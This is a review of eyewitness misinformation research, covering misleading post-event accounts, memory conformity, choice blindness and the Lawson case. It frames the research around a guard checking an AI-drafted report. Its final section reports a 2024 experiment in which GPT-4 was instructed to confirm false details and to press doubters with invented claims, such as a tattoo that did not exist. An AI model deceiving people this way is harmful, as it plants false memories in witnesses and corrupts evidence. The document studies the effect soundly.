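Loftus and Hoffman concluded that people mostly accept misinformation when they have no original memory, and that memory impairment plays some role. Ayers and Reder reached a similar conclusion nine years later. They calculated that misled people in the early experiments were generally 30–40% less accurate than controls, in relative terms. Experiments designed to rule out guessing strategies and deference sometimes found differences of 10–20%, though others found none and a few found very large ones.

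### Telling people that the account was wrong

If people are deferring to a text, they should stop once they learn it is wrong. In *Misleading Suggestions Can Impair Eyewitnesses' Ability to Remember Event Details*, Lindsay (1990) truthfully told participants before the final test that the later account contained no correct answers to the questions. They therefore had good reason to leave out anything they remembered from it.

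Some of them heard the account soon after the slides and took the test two days later, which made the two experiences hard to tell apart. Others heard it two days after the slides, just before the test, and could easily separate it from what they had seen. The first group often reported the false details even though they knew the account was wrong, so they can't have been deferring to it. The second group mostly kept those details out of their answers. Yet both groups recalled fewer of the original details they had been misled about than of the control details, so knowing that the account was wrong could prevent a false answer without helping people recall what they had seen.

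Belli, Lindsay and colleagues (1994), in *Memory impairment and source misattribution in postevent misinformation experiments*, showed 72 students the slides of the maintenance man, followed by a written account that got some details wrong. Twelve minutes after the slides ended, they told the students that the account had contradicted the slides on some points and asked them to write down everything they remembered about each object, including both versions if they remembered two. The students recalled 36.8% of the original details that the account had contradicted, compared with 47.2% of the control details, which it had not contradicted.

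Guessing was a problem here too. A control student who couldn't remember the tool might guess "hammer" correctly, whereas a student who could write "screwdriver" had less need to guess another tool. So Belli and colleagues ran another 36 students through the experiment without showing them the objects. These students' guesses would have been right for 7.8% of control details and 2.8% of contradicted ones, a difference of 5 percentage points, or about half the original gap. When the researchers removed the objects most affected by guessing, along with two that people rarely recalled, recall was still 49.0% for control details and 36.5% for contradicted ones. They ran three further experiments to control better for guessing and again found poorer recall of the contradicted details.

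On about a quarter of the questions where the account had misled them, the students wrote down both the original detail and the false one. So a false detail doesn't have to erase the original. The guard could remember both the lone man at the door and the two men in the draft.

### Mistaking the text for the event

If she remembers both, she still has to work out which of them she saw. *Source Monitoring* (Johnson, Hashtroudi and Lindsay, 1993) sets out the standard theory of how people do this. Memories of things people saw tend to include more detail about sights, sounds and setting, while memories of things they imagined or reasoned out tend to include more traces of that mental effort. People usually judge quickly, from how a memory feels. Sometimes they stop and reason about it ("I can't have seen his face, because he had his back to me"), but this takes time, effort and a reason to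 be suspicious.

A vivid draft could mislead the guard's quick judgement, especially because she would have pictured the second man at the right door, on the right night, beside a doorman she knows.

To test for source confusion, researchers ask people whether each detail came from the slides, the text, both or neither. This makes people think about sources, which an ordinary memory test does not, so it often shrinks the misinformation effect, as it did in the wallet-theft experiment by Tousignant and colleagues. Much of what looks like false memory on an ordinary test may therefore arise because people haven't considered where they got the detail.

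Zaragoza and Lane (1994), in *Source Misattributions and the Suggestibility of Eyewitness Memory*, found that misled people sometimes claimed to remember seeing things they had only read about, even when the test asked specifically about sources. This happened more often when the false details came in questions about the event than when they came in a narrative, perhaps because answering a question makes people picture the event again. A draft is a narrative, but a conscientious reviewer recalls the scene to check each sentence, much as she would to answer a question. She might therefore be more open to source confusion than someone who skims.

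The students tested by Belli and colleagues made this mistake fairly rarely. They wrote down a false detail from the account 117 times, and in 11 of those cases they wrote it twice, meaning they believed they had both seen it and read it. But the researchers had just told them to expect contradictions, and only 12 minutes had passed since they saw the slides.

Source confusion is the explanation that matters most for the second man. The debate about overwriting concerns one detail replacing another, such as a screwdriver replacing a hammer. The danger here is that the guard will add the second man, without replacing anyone, to a scene she otherwise remembers well. The modified test can't detect that kind of addition.

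### Can people get the original back?

Recognition of a detail can recover after misleading information has impaired it, which overwriting alone would not explain. Paul Windschitl tested this in 1996 with pictures of faces, in experiments that Ayers and Reder describe. People saw a series of labelled faces, such as a bride, and then a second series in which some of the labels came with a similar face instead. On a modified test, they chose between the original face and a new one. After 45 minutes, people recognised 74.8% of the control faces, but only 63.2% of the faces that had been followed by a lookalike. After 48 hours, recognition of the control faces had dropped to 69.1%, but recognition of the others had risen to 68.6%.

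An overwritten memory shouldn't improve with time. In Ayers and Reder's explanation of the recovery, the lookalike came to mind more easily at first because it was more recent. But recent memories fade quickly, and two days later the two faces were about equally easy to recall. Ayers and Reder thought researchers were approaching a consensus that the old and new details both stay in memory and compete.

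Belli and three other colleagues had found the reverse pattern four years earlier. On the modified test, misled people did worse than controls after five to seven days (67% against 75% in one experiment and 70% against 80% in another), but not after 15 minutes. However, the short-delay groups saw each slide for only 0.3 seconds, to keep their test from being too easy, while the long-delay groups saw each for five seconds. Windschitl avoided that problem, so his results are better evidence about the effect of time. But they concern similar faces, not a false written account, so the guard's memory may not recover in two days.

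The most encouraging evidence comes from Oeberst and Blank (2012), *Undoing suggestive influence on memory*. They first produced an ordinary misinformation effect, then told participants that they had been given misinformation, a procedure they call enlightenment, and tested them again. The effect disappeared completely in all three experiments, in one case even after five weeks.

Complete reversal is hard to reconcile with widespread overwriting, but it doesn't prove that each person recovered a lost memory. Someone who never noticed the hammer can stop answering "screwdriver" once she knows that the text was false, and she will then guess as well as any control participant. The group's score recovers even though she still doesn't know which tool it was. Complete reversal is also in tension with the results of Lindsay and of Belli and colleagues, whose participants knew that the account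 contained errors and still recalled less. Perhaps enlightenment is more thorough than an ordinary warning, or perhaps the remaining loss is too small to show up every time. Blank and Launay (2014), in *How to protect eyewitness memory against the misinformation effect*, pooled the studies of warnings given after misinformation. The benefits of these warnings vary with how they are given.

Researchers have reversed other memory distortions in similar ways. In *Enlightenment beats prejudice*, participants read other people's self-descriptions and then answered memory questions that came with stereotype labels. The labels distorted their answers. A week later, participants whom the researchers told about the manipulation remembered the original descriptions properly again, while the others' answers remained distorted.

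In *Rich false memories of autobiographical events can be reversed*, Oeberst, Wachendörfer and colleagues (2021) led people, over three interviews, to remember events from their own lives that had never happened. Without identifying the invented events, they then reminded people that memories can come from family stories or photographs, and that repeated questioning can create false ones. The share of people with false memories fell back to its level at the first interview, about 15% or 25% depending on how strongly the interviewers had pushed. A year later, after a full explanation, it was 5%. True memories were affected much less. This is hopeful for reviewers because the reminders worked without anyone pointing out what was false. But it's probably easier to give up an entire childhood event, for which there is no real memory, than one extra man in a scene that did take place.

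### Does remembering make a memory easier to rewrite?

Neuroscientists have revived a version of the overwriting idea. According to the reconsolidation account, recalling a memory makes it temporarily unstable, and the brain has to store it again. New information that arrives during this period, which may last a few hours, could become part of the old memory. This account became popular after Nader, Schafe and LeDoux (2000) reported in *Fear Memories Require Protein Synthesis in the Amygdala for Reconsolidation After Retrieval* that rats lost an established fear when the researchers reminded them of it and then injected a drug that stops the brain from making new proteins.

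If the same thing happens when people read false accounts, checking a draft could make the guard's memory vulnerable to the draft's errors. The guard recalls the scene to judge one sentence, then reads the next while the memory is unstable.

In *Recalling a Witnessed Event Increases Eyewitness Suggestibility*, Chan, Thomas and Bulevich reported that recalling an event before receiving misinformation made people more suggestible, which fits this prediction. They had expected the opposite, because recalling something usually strengthens the memory. Reconsolidation would explain the result, but so would a difference in attention. People who have just answered questions about certain details may pay more attention when the account mentions them, and so learn the false versions better.

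Chan and LaPaglia (2013) made a more direct case that the memory itself can change in *Impairing Existing Declarative Memory in Humans by Disrupting Reconsolidation*. In six experiments, they found that new information could impair a two-day-old memory, but only if it arrived soon after people had recalled that memory. They argued that source confusion couldn't fully explain the loss.

Other researchers have had trouble getting such effects. *Postretrieval New Learning Does Not Reliably Induce Human Memory Updating via Reconsolidation* (Hardwicke, Taqi and Shanks, 2016) reports four failed attempts to repeat a well-known experiment on sequences of finger movements. In three more experiments with sequences like phone numbers, recalling the old material seemed to protect it. A meta-analysis published the following year, *Does Reactivation Trigger Episodic Memory Change?* (Scully, Napper and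 Hupbach), however, found that memories were more vulnerable to interference after people had recalled them, especially if the memories were older or took the form of a story.

Reconsolidation is well supported in animals, but its role in the misinformation effect remains unsettled. If people do worse on a memory test after recalling an event and then reading a false account of it, researchers can't tell from the score alone whether the brain has rewritten the old memory or stored a strong competing memory alongside it. If people later recovered the original memory, that would count against rewriting, but if they didn't, it could mean that nobody has found the right cue.

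### What the guard could recover

These explanations make different predictions about a guard who tells a lawyer there were two men and then learns that the draft got the number wrong.

| Explanation | Can she recover the original? | Would it help to tell her that the draft was wrong? |
|---|---|---|
| Overwriting, including by reconsolidation | No | She can withdraw "two", but can't remember "one" |
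| Blocking | Yes, perhaps after more time or with better cues | Partly, because she knows to keep searching |
| Gap-filling | No, because she had no memory of the number when she read the draft | Yes, she can say that she doesn't know |
| Deference | Yes, immediately | Yes, completely |
| Source confusion | Only if she also stored the original | Yes, if she can work out which details came from the draft |

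A correct answer after a warning is therefore not good evidence that the guard has access to her own memory if she could have worked out the answer another way. If the lawyer tells her "the draft wrongly said two men", she can infer that there was one. Her answer would be more informative if the lawyer told her only that the draft contained mistakes and asked her to describe who was at the door.

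That warning would be harder for the guard to use than for most participants in these experiments. Lindsay could tell people that none of the answers in the account were right, but most of what the guard read was true. If she rejects everything she remembers from the draft, she will also reject accurate details. In *Eyewitness Recall and Testimony*, Pansky, Koriat and Goldsmith describe how a witness gives an answer only if it seems likely enough to be correct, given the consequences of being wrong. Otherwise she says something vaguer or declines to answer. After a general warning, the guard might say "one or two" instead of "two men", or "there was some contact" instead of the accurate "he pushed past the doorman". Her answers would contain fewer errors from the draft, but also less of what she saw.

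How much she could recall probably depends on what she noticed at the door. She probably stored the number of men, and the evidence on blocking and reversal gives some reason to expect that she could still recall it. But if she never noticed the hand on the sleeve, telling her that the draft left something out would make her less sure of her account without giving her anything to add.

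## Does it matter whose account it appears to be?

Where the guard thinks the draft came from may affect how much she trusts it and how easily she confuses it with her own memory. In most of the experiments described so far, the false details came from an experimenter's question or a text written by a stranger. Psychologists have also tested false details that came from another witness or appeared in what looked like the participant's own earlier statement. A draft that begins "I saw two men" resembles both of these kinds of account in some ways.

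### Another witness's account

*Memory Conformity Between Eyewitnesses* (Gabbert, Wright and colleagues, 2012) describes an experiment from 2000 in which Daniel Wright and two colleagues gave pairs of people a storybook with 21 colour pictures of a crime. The two books in each pair differed only in whether the culprit had an accomplice. Everyone answered questions about the pictures and rated their confidence. The members of each pair initially disagreed about the accomplice, in line with the books they had seen. After they discussed what they had seen and answered the questions again, most pairs agreed. The person who had been more confident at the start tended to persuade the other.

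This is some evidence that a later account can change reports even of a crime's central details, which the founding experiments mostly left untested.

Something similar seems to have happened after the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995. Three employees were in the shop where Timothy McVeigh rented the truck he used. One was confident that McVeigh had come with another man. The other two didn't describe a second man at first, but they remembered him after talking to their colleague. The FBI searched for him at great expense, and now thinks he was an innocent customer who rented a different truck the next day.

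In *Memory conformity* (2003), Gabbert, Memon and Allan showed the members of each pair the same crime filmed from different angles, so that each person saw something the other couldn't. Some pairs then discussed the crime and others didn't, before everyone recalled it alone. Among those who had talked, 71% reported at least one of two details that only their partner's film had shown, which is the best-known figure in this field. People aged 60 to 80 were no more susceptible than people aged 18 to 30.

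That figure is the share of people who reported at least one of the two details, so the average rate for each detail was somewhere between 36% and 71%. Outside a laboratory, it is also often sensible to accept a fellow witness's account.

Michelle Meade and Henry Roediger looked more closely at whether people believe they saw such details themselves. *When Eyewitnesses Talk*, by Wright, Memon and colleagues, describes the experiments, which Meade and Roediger published in 2002. People looked at slides of cluttered rooms, then took turns recalling the contents with a partner who was secretly working for the researchers and mentioned objects that hadn't been there. Many people later reported those objects when recalling the rooms on their own. When asked where each one had come from, they mostly said they remembered it from the slides, or from both the slides and the partner.

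People can also pick up false memories from the written account of a partner who isn't present. In *The effects of initial testing on false recall and false recognition*, Huff, Davis and Meade (2013) showed 72 students six photographs of household scenes for 15 seconds each. The students then read lists of what five previous participants had supposedly remembered. The researchers had made up these lists and included objects that weren't in the photographs. The students later recalled 6% of the absent objects when no list had mentioned them, 15% when one had and 40% when four had. Huff and colleagues point out that an added object doesn't contradict anything in particular that the reader remembers, so it should be harder to notice than a changed one, such as a hammer that has become a screwdriver. The same reasoning applies to a man added to an account.

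### Talking and reading

The guard reads her draft alone, so it matters whether a false detail is less persuasive on paper than in conversation. The evidence conflicts. In another experiment in the 2012 review, people watched a simulated crime and then met the same four false details either in a conversation with a confederate or in a text supposedly written by an earlier participant. Those who had the conversation were more likely to report the false details. Paterson and Kemp (2006), in *Comparing methods of encountering post‐event information*, also concluded that suggestions from a fellow witness were especially powerful.

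In *Reevaluating the potency of the memory conformity effect* (Bodner, Musch and Azad, 2009), participants watched a video of a crime, then learned about details it hadn't shown by discussing it with another participant, reading another participant's report or watching another version of the video. Those who talked, however, were no more likely than the others to report those details as part of their own video. *Are co-witnesses special?* describes two further experiments, which compared fellow witnesses with interviewers and found no evidence that the witnesses were more misleading.

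The use of confederates may explain part of the conflict. A trained confederate mentions every false detail on cue, while an ordinary partner may forget one or back down when challenged. But in every study that tested reading, people reported false details afterward, so the guard can't rely on the written form to protect her memory.

### Being agreeable, deferring and misremembering

Researchers have found some ways of telling politeness, deference and false memory apart as reasons for repeating another witness's mistake.

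One approach is to vary how much the answer matters. In a 1996 experiment described by Wright and colleagues, people picked a culprit from a line-up alongside a confederate who sometimes chose the wrong person. When the task was easy, people would knowingly give the wrong answer to avoid disagreeing, but they did so less if they believed that the police and courts would use the results. When the task was hard, this belief made people more likely to follow the confederate, because they badly wanted to be right but weren't sure of their own memory.

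This means that reminding reviewers that a court may read the report may not always make them more careful. The reminder should help the guard insist that there was one man if she is sure of it, but it might make her more inclined to leave the draft as it is if she is unsure.

Wright and colleagues found that conformity was large both when people answered in public and when they answered in secret. A secret answer can't offend anybody, so politeness can't be the whole explanation.

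People also give way more often to someone they think had a better view. In one study, researchers told some participants that they had looked at pictures for half as long as their partner, and others that they had looked for twice as long. Those who thought they had looked for less time were more likely to believe the partner. It also matters who the other people are. In another study, students tried to pick out a thief from a line-up that didn't include him, so all of them were wrong. The researchers then told them that either 97% or 4% of a group of other people had made the same choice. When the group was made up of police officers, the higher figure raised the students' faith in their own memories and the lower one reduced it, but when it was made up of schoolchildren, the figure made no difference. Horry, Palmer and colleagues, in *Memory conformity for confidently recognized items*,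 found that a partner's answer could sway people even about things they confidently recognised.

It is harder to say how often people come to misremember. In one experiment that Wright and colleagues describe, people who had discussed an event wrote their own accounts and then circled anything they remembered only from their partner. They circled about half of the wrong details and said they remembered the other half from the event itself. But Bodner and colleagues' participants attributed most of the details to their true source. Telling people to leave out details they remembered only from the other source also greatly reduced the effect, as one would expect if many of them had known where the details came from.

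Paterson, Kemp and McIntyre (2011), in *Can a witness report hearsay evidence unintentionally?*, got a less reassuring result. Their participants discussed an event with a partner and gave their own accounts a week later. Neither warning them about misinformation nor asking for the source of each memory reduced the number of details they repeated from their partner. The researchers suggested that the participants' memories might have changed. The delay could partly explain the result, because people often forget who told them something before they forget what they were told. Lawyers usually question witnesses after a much longer delay.

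### An account that appears to be one's own

Nobody in these experiments thought that the misleading account was their own. But people often fail to notice when someone has changed a choice they made, which is called choice blindness. *(Choice) Blind Justice* (Cochran, Greenspan and colleagues, 2018) describes an experiment in which researchers had supermarket shoppers choose between two jams, then secretly gave them a second taste of the one they had rejected. Two-thirds didn't notice, even while explaining why they preferred it. In another experiment, researchers secretly reversed some of the statements that people had agreed or disagreed with in a survey about political and moral questions. People missed the change more than half of the time, and many went on to argue for the opposite of what they had said.

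Cochran (2015), in *Consequences of Choice Blindness on Memory*, a thesis supervised by Loftus, applied this idea to witnesses in an online study of 180 students. The students watched a three-minute slideshow in which somebody steals a woman's wallet. After about 15 minutes of personality questionnaires, they answered ten questions about the slideshow, each on a 15-point scale. For example, they rated the thief's height on a scale from 5 feet 7 inches to 6 feet 2 inches. After more questionnaires, they saw the ten answers again, but Cochran had moved three of them by four points. A student who had put the thief at 5 feet 10 might now read 6 feet or 5 feet 8. He told half of the students that these were their own answers and the other half that they were another participant's.

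To make sure the students took in the altered answers, Cochran followed each one with a difficult or impossible question about the same detail, such as the brand of the thief's jacket. He told them that looking back at earlier answers would help them remember. After a final set of questionnaires, the students answered the original ten questions again.

The results below exclude 15 students who failed simple attention checks. On the final test, the students changed 61% of the answers that Cochran had altered and 41% of those he had left alone. When they changed an altered answer, they moved it towards the alteration 81.5% of the time. Changes to the other answers went left and right equally often.

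The 81.5% figure is easy to misread because it leaves out the answers that stayed the same. Counting those, about half of the altered answers moved towards the alteration. About a fifth of the unaltered answers also moved in any given direction, because people are inconsistent, so the alteration accounts for a difference of roughly 30 percentage points. On average, the students moved about one point towards an answer that Cochran had shifted by four points.

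Even that may be slightly too high. Cochran chose the direction of each alteration at random, unless the answer was so close to an end of the scale that he had to move it inwards. This applies to 8 of the 15 points on the scale. People who first give an extreme answer tend to give a less extreme one the second time, so some of these answers would have moved in the direction of the alteration anyway. The students had also just seen their real answers to the other seven questions, which would have made those answers easier to repeat.

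For anyone designing a first-person draft, the most useful result is that students did not trust an answer more when they thought it was theirs. The alterations had a bigger effect on students who thought they were reading someone else's answers, when the effect was measured by the size of the changes in any direction. There was no significant difference between the two groups in how far their answers moved towards the alteration.

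Cochran suggests that students who thought they were reading their own answers sometimes noticed the alterations and so resisted them. This is plausible, but he measured noticing only at the end, by asking what the study was about and whether anything had seemed odd. Only seven students mentioned anything clearly related to the alterations. The most generous count is 36%, but it includes students who may have guessed the study's purpose from a list of four.

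### The switched photograph

Cochran, Greenspan, Bogart and Loftus published this experiment and a second one in 2016, and called the result memory blindness. In the second experiment, people watched a slideshow of a man stealing a stereo from a car and chose him from six photographs. Later, the researchers showed some of them the photograph they had chosen, some a different one from the line-up and some no photograph. Those who saw a photograph had to explain why they had chosen it. Finally, everybody chose again from the same six photographs.

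Over half of those who saw the wrong photograph did not notice the switch. Of those who missed it, 54% chose a different man the second time, compared with 13% of those who noticed. Among everyone who saw the wrong photograph, 35% chose a different man.

People who failed to notice the switch were four times as likely to change their minds, but this doesn't show that failing to notice was the cause, because nobody assigned people to notice it or miss it. Suppose that half of the participants barely remembered the thief. They would often accept the wrong photograph and, because they were guessing, often pick someone different the second time. The others would remember him clearly, spot the switch and choose him again. People who noticed the switch would then be more consistent even if the wrong photograph had no effect on anyone.

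Two results show that the photograph affected people's choices. People who saw the wrong one changed their choice significantly more often than control participants, even when those who noticed the switch were included. Stille, Norin and Sikström (2017), in *Self-delivered misinformation*, report that 57% of those who missed the switch and then changed their choice picked the man in the wrong photograph. If they had chosen at random from the other five men, 20% would have picked him.

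These percentages mean that about 31% of the people who missed the switch later chose the man in the wrong photograph. Another 23% chose someone nobody had suggested, which looks more like weak memory. So the wrong photograph probably changes some people's choices, but by less than the gap between 54% and 13% suggests. Weak memory can't easily be traced to any type of person. *Choice Blindness as Misinformation*, a thesis on a line-up experiment of the same design, found no personality trait or behaviour that distinguished people who noticed the switch from people who didn't.

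Sagana, Sauerland and Merckelbach (2014), in *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur*, tested the link with memory more directly. They asked 88 people to rate the likeability of 20 faces from 1 to 10, then showed them their ratings and asked them to explain some. The researchers had moved three of those ratings by three points each, and people noticed 107 of the 264 alterations. The researchers then revealed that they had changed some ratings, without saying which, and asked people to recall the originals.

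People recalled their original rating exactly for 43% of the alterations they had missed and 52% of those they had noticed, which was not a significant difference. They gave the altered rating only about 3% of the time. So people can explain and defend an answer they never gave and still recall their real one a few minutes later. The alterations did have some effect on memory, since the recalled ratings were slightly off in the direction of the change.

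This is encouraging, but the faces were on the screen during the final test. People who had forgotten a rating could look at the face and rate it again, which the guard can't do with the doorway.

### Looking for the effect again

The task in the experiment by Stille and colleagues was closer to that of a reviewer checking a report. They showed 54 people, one at a time, a four-minute film of two men kidnapping a woman. Each person then marked on a 96-millimetre line how far they agreed with each of 20 statements about the film, such as "The older man wears glasses". While one experimenter kept the person talking or writing, a second peeled off a hidden sticker and replaced three of the marks. The person then had to explain ten of the answers, including the altered ones, and afterwards filled in a questionnaire about the film.

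People corrected 61% of the altered answers, usually assuming that they had misread the statement or marked the wrong end of the line. Only eight people voiced any suspicion that someone had tampered with their answers. When people accepted an alteration, their later answer moved in the same direction 68% of the time. They changed only 19% of their unaltered answers.

These were important details, such as whether one of the men had a knife or hit the woman, so the effect isn't limited to trivial ones. But the comparison has the same weakness as the one between people who missed the switched photograph and people who noticed it. The 68% covers only the alterations that people accepted, and they probably accepted more where their memory was poor. If people accepted 39% of the alterations and their answers later shifted toward 68% of those, their answers shifted toward about a quarter of all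 the alterations. The final questionnaire also followed without a delay, so people may have wanted to stand by what they had just said aloud, although most had been willing to correct themselves.

When people moved a mark back to where they thought it belonged, they missed their original position by about 8 millimetres on average. Of these corrections, 64% were on the side nearer to the false mark, 19% were on the other side, and the rest matched exactly. This might mean that a false answer has some influence even on people who reject it. However, many of the original marks were probably close to an end of the line, which left little room to err away from the false mark. If the effect is real, the guard might change "shoved" to "pushed hard", when she would have written "pushed past" without the draft.

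Other attempts have found less of an effect. Stille and colleagues describe earlier line-up studies by Sagana and others. In a field study, passers-by chatted with two people posing as tourists and later tried to pick them out from photographs. When the researchers switched a chosen photograph for another, the passers-by missed the switch 41% of the time. In studies using filmed crimes, people missed either none of the switches or about 6%. A day later, only two of 37 people chose differently, and neither chose the person in the switched photograph.

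Time makes switches harder to notice. Cochran and colleagues describe a study in which researchers asked people about their past misconduct, such as shoplifting, and then made some of their answers more incriminating. People missed about 15% of these changes when they saw the answers in the same session and 36% in a follow-up study with a week's delay. Warnings may not compensate for this. *Warnings to Counter Choice Blindness for Identification Decisions* reports that a warning led people to notice switches sooner but not more often.

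Memory blindness occurred in some experiments, but its size depends heavily on what people are checking and when. People easily miss a slight change in height, but they may or may not miss a different face. No participant in these studies had to decide whether an extra person belonged in their own written account of a scene.

### State v. Lawson

Cochran and colleagues illustrate the danger with a case from Oregon. In August 2003, someone shot Norris and Sheryl Hilde while they were camping, killing Norris and critically injuring Sheryl. Sheryl told a first responder that the gunman was a man she had seen earlier at the campsite, Samuel Lawson. But she also identified the helicopter pilot as the gunman, and said she hadn't seen anyone's face.

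Two days after the shooting, she was on medication and couldn't speak because of a breathing tube. She failed to pick Lawson out of a set of photographs, but the police asked her a series of leading questions, and by the end she had indicated that the man from the campsite was the gunman. A month later she again failed to pick him out. A week after that, officers asked her to review her answers from the hospital interview, which she no longer remembered. She came to believe that Lawson had shot her, and at his trial she testified that she "always knew it was him". A jury or judge who heard only that sentence would not have known how uncertain she had once been. The court convicted Lawson in 2005, and prosecutors dropped the charges in 2014.

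The case shows how a record can outlast the memory of making it and then become a reason for believing what it contains. It doesn't show that reviewing the record changed Hilde's memory. Her injuries, the drugs, the leading questions and the repeated interviews could all have affected what she remembered, and nobody can know what she would have said at the trial if she had never seen her earlier answers. Cochran and colleagues acknowledge that they can't establish what happened in any individual case. The police also hadn't secretly changed her answers, as the researchers did in the experiments, although the questions had shaped what she said.

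### What kind of source is a draft?

The guard might treat the draft like a colleague's account, a recording or her own notes. Each comparison is partly right but could mislead her.

Like a colleague's account, the draft comes from outside the guard's memory and may contain things she missed. It also sounds certain throughout. "One of them shoved the doorman" reads the same whether the transcript supports it well or hardly at all, and in the storybook experiment, the more confident person usually prevailed. But a colleague who reported two men would have been looking at the door, and the guard would be right to give that some weight, whereas the software had only the words the microphone picked up. She also doesn't risk offending anyone by deleting a sentence, so the wish to be agreeable should matter much less than it does between witnesses. The other two reasons for conforming, deference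 and confusion, remain.

The draft can be compared to a recording because it is based on one. The microphone did pick up "We're together!", and if the guard remembers different words, she should probably trust the recording. But the second man isn't on it. The software inferred him from those words, and the draft presents him no differently from details with firmer evidence. People who thought their partner had looked at a picture for twice as long as they had were more willing to believe the partner. A camera that was running throughout may likewise seem to have missed nothing, so the guard could easily make the mistake of trusting the software's guesses as much as the recording.

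The draft resembles the guard's own notes in form, because it uses "I" and describes what she did and saw, but when she first opens it she knows that she didn't write it. Cochran's participants had really answered the questions, so they could catch an alteration by remembering either the event or what they had said. The guard hasn't given an account yet, so she can only check the draft against her memory of the event. At this stage she is more like the students who thought they were reading another participant's answers, and the alterations affected those students at least as much.

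Signing the report changes this. When she reads it again months later, she may not remember which sentences she wrote, which she corrected and which she let through. If the report still mentions the second man, she will read, in the first person and over her own signature, that she saw him. No one has altered the report since she approved it, so there is no switch for her to notice. Her position is then more like Hilde's than like that of the people in Cochran's experiments. The police showed Hilde answers she had given but could no longer remember giving.

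## What have experiments with AI-supplied errors found?

Between 2024 and 2026, several teams gave people false details from a language model. People who received them generally gave more wrong answers afterwards, consistent with the older research. But none of these experiments had people witness an event, correct an AI-written account of it, and then take a test that could distinguish a changed memory from trust in the text.

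### An AI-generated police report

Spearing and colleagues had 432 people read an accurate summary of a domestic-violence incident. Twenty-four hours later, they read a police report produced by generative AI, which was either accurate or contained misinformation. They then took memory tests and rated their perceptions of the incident. The misinformation significantly impaired their memory and influenced their perceptions.

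Everyone in that comparison read a report, so the difference between the groups may combine the harm from false details with the benefit from true ones, as in the first traffic-sign experiment. That combined figure would help a police department decide how much to spend on accurate drafts, but a department deciding whether officers should work without drafts would also need results from a group that read no report.

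The participants knew about the incident only from the summary, so the experiment measured how well they remembered one text after reading another. Misinformation could therefore affect them more or less than it would affect a witness. Two texts about the same incident are easy to mix up, whereas a guard who stood near the door also remembers the faces and the noise. But a summary already states the important facts in words, so it is fairly easy to compare with another text, while the guard has to compare the word "shoved" with a movement she may never have described to herself.

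Some participants may also have deferred to the police report because it looked more official than the summary.

The misinformation had a stronger effect on people who strongly identified with the police. That is worrying, because police officers presumably identify with the police more than most people do. One possible reason for the stronger effect is that people who identify with the police put more trust in anything that looks like a police report. This may not apply to an officer checking a draft about her own actions, because she knows that software wrote it. Another possible reason is that they find errors easier to accept when the errors make the police look good, which could apply to her too.

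Spearing and colleagues also tested two safeguards: reading the report for mistakes, called active error monitoring, and watching body-worn camera footage of the incident. In the paper's abstract, they call these safeguards "largely effective" at reducing the effects of the misinformation. In a May 2026 conference abstract, *Can Current Safeguards Protect Against Misinformation In an AI-Generated Police-Incident Report?*, Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues write more cautiously of "partial protection".

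Both descriptions can be right. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80% of people answer correctly after an accurate report and 60% after a false one, and that looking for errors raises the 60% to 75%. Looking for errors would then remove three-quarters of the harm, but one reader in twenty would still give a wrong answer where they would have given a right one after an accurate report. Neither abstract gives effect sizes, so the true figures could be better or worse.

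Error monitoring is the more relevant safeguard here, because the guard's job is to look for errors. The result suggests that the older experiments overstate the risk to someone who is actively looking for mistakes, since most of their participants had no reason to look. It also suggests that many participants still remembered the correct details when they opened the false report, since they would otherwise have had trouble spotting the errors. But a guard at the end of a shift may not search as hard as someone a researcher has just told to search.

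Footage helps in a different way, by letting people answer from what they see on screen instead of relying on the summary. A result from Wiechert and colleagues fits this explanation. They found no misinformation effect on a two-option test when people received the misleading information before the original event instead of after it, though they warned that the reversed order might itself explain the result. Footage may therefore give people a new memory to answer from without improving the old one, which would be enough for the guard if her camera had been pointing at the door.

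### A false report by a human officer

Footage helped less in an earlier study, where a person wrote the report. *Believing is Seeing* (Jones, Crozier and Strange, 2017) used a real six-minute body-camera recording in which a police officer tries to get a drunk young man out of a hotel and ends up beating him with a baton. The officer wrote in his report that the man had elbowed him, which the footage doesn't show. The researchers added a second false claim, that the man had a knife in his pocket. Another 43 people watched the footage, and all of them said there was no knife.

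In the first of two experiments, 408 people read the report, watched the footage or did both, in either order. They answered questions, including six on which the report and the footage differed. Even people who had watched the footage reached conclusions that matched the officer's false claims. Those who had both sources viewed the officer more favourably and the man less favourably, and were more likely to think the force was justified. The more people identified with the police, the more their recollections matched the report.

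Footage may reduce the harm from a false report without eliminating it, which would reconcile this result with the newer study, in which footage largely removed the problem. The two studies answer different questions. Spearing and colleagues tested whether footage helps people who have read a false report. Jones and colleagues also had a group that saw only the footage, so they could test whether a false report still does harm when people have watched what really happened on video.

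Who wrote the report may also matter. An officer who writes that a man elbowed him was there and would have felt the blow, even if the camera missed it. Some participants may have taken his word for it even though they saw no blow. A language model wasn't there, so readers have less reason to believe it over a video. This is only a possible explanation, because the two studies used different incidents and reports.

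### A chatbot that backs up its own mistakes

In *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories*, Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) showed 200 people a silent, two-and-a-half-minute security recording of an armed robbery at a shop. After a short game of Pac-Man, 150 of them answered 25 yes-or-no questions about the robbery. Five of the questions contained false details, a technique Loftus had used in her barn experiment. One asked about a security camera outside the store "where the robbers dropped off the car", although the robbers had come on foot.

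Fifty people answered these questions in an online survey. Another 50 got them from a scripted program that the researchers introduced as an AI police chatbot. A third group of 50 got them from a chatbot that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4 and also commented on their answers. A control group of 50 answered no misleading questions.

The researchers had instructed GPT-4 to back up the false details. When someone accepted that there was a car, the chatbot called the answer correct and added that the camera had probably filmed the vehicle and perhaps the robbers' faces. It also pushed back when people doubted a false detail. One participant wasn't sure that any of the robbers had a tattoo, and in fact none did. The chatbot replied that the answer didn't match the records and that only a small percentage of people had noticed the tattoo. The participant later reported having seen it.

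After another short break, everyone answered 25 questions about the video on a scale from "definitely no" to "definitely yes". The researchers counted each answer on the "yes" side about one of the five false details as a false memory. They repeated the test a week later with the 194 people who came back.

| Group | False details accepted on the first day | False details accepted a week later |
|---|---|---|
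| No misleading questions | 10.8% | 20.4% |
| Survey | 21.6% | 29.2% |
| Scripted chatbot | 26.8% | 28.4% |
| Generative chatbot | 36.4% | 36.8% |

These are percentages of the five details, not of people. The generative chatbot's 36.4% means people accepted an average of 1.82 false details.

The generative chatbot misled people significantly more than the survey or the scripted chatbot did. The survey and the scripted chatbot asked identical questions, and their results did not differ reliably, even though only the chatbot claimed to be an AI working for the police. So there is little sign that people believed a detail more because an AI had mentioned it. The feedback seems to explain the generative chatbot's larger effect, and a human interviewer who gave the same feedback might well have misled people as much. Chan and colleagues cite earlier research in which confirming people's answers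 increased false memories in witness interviews.

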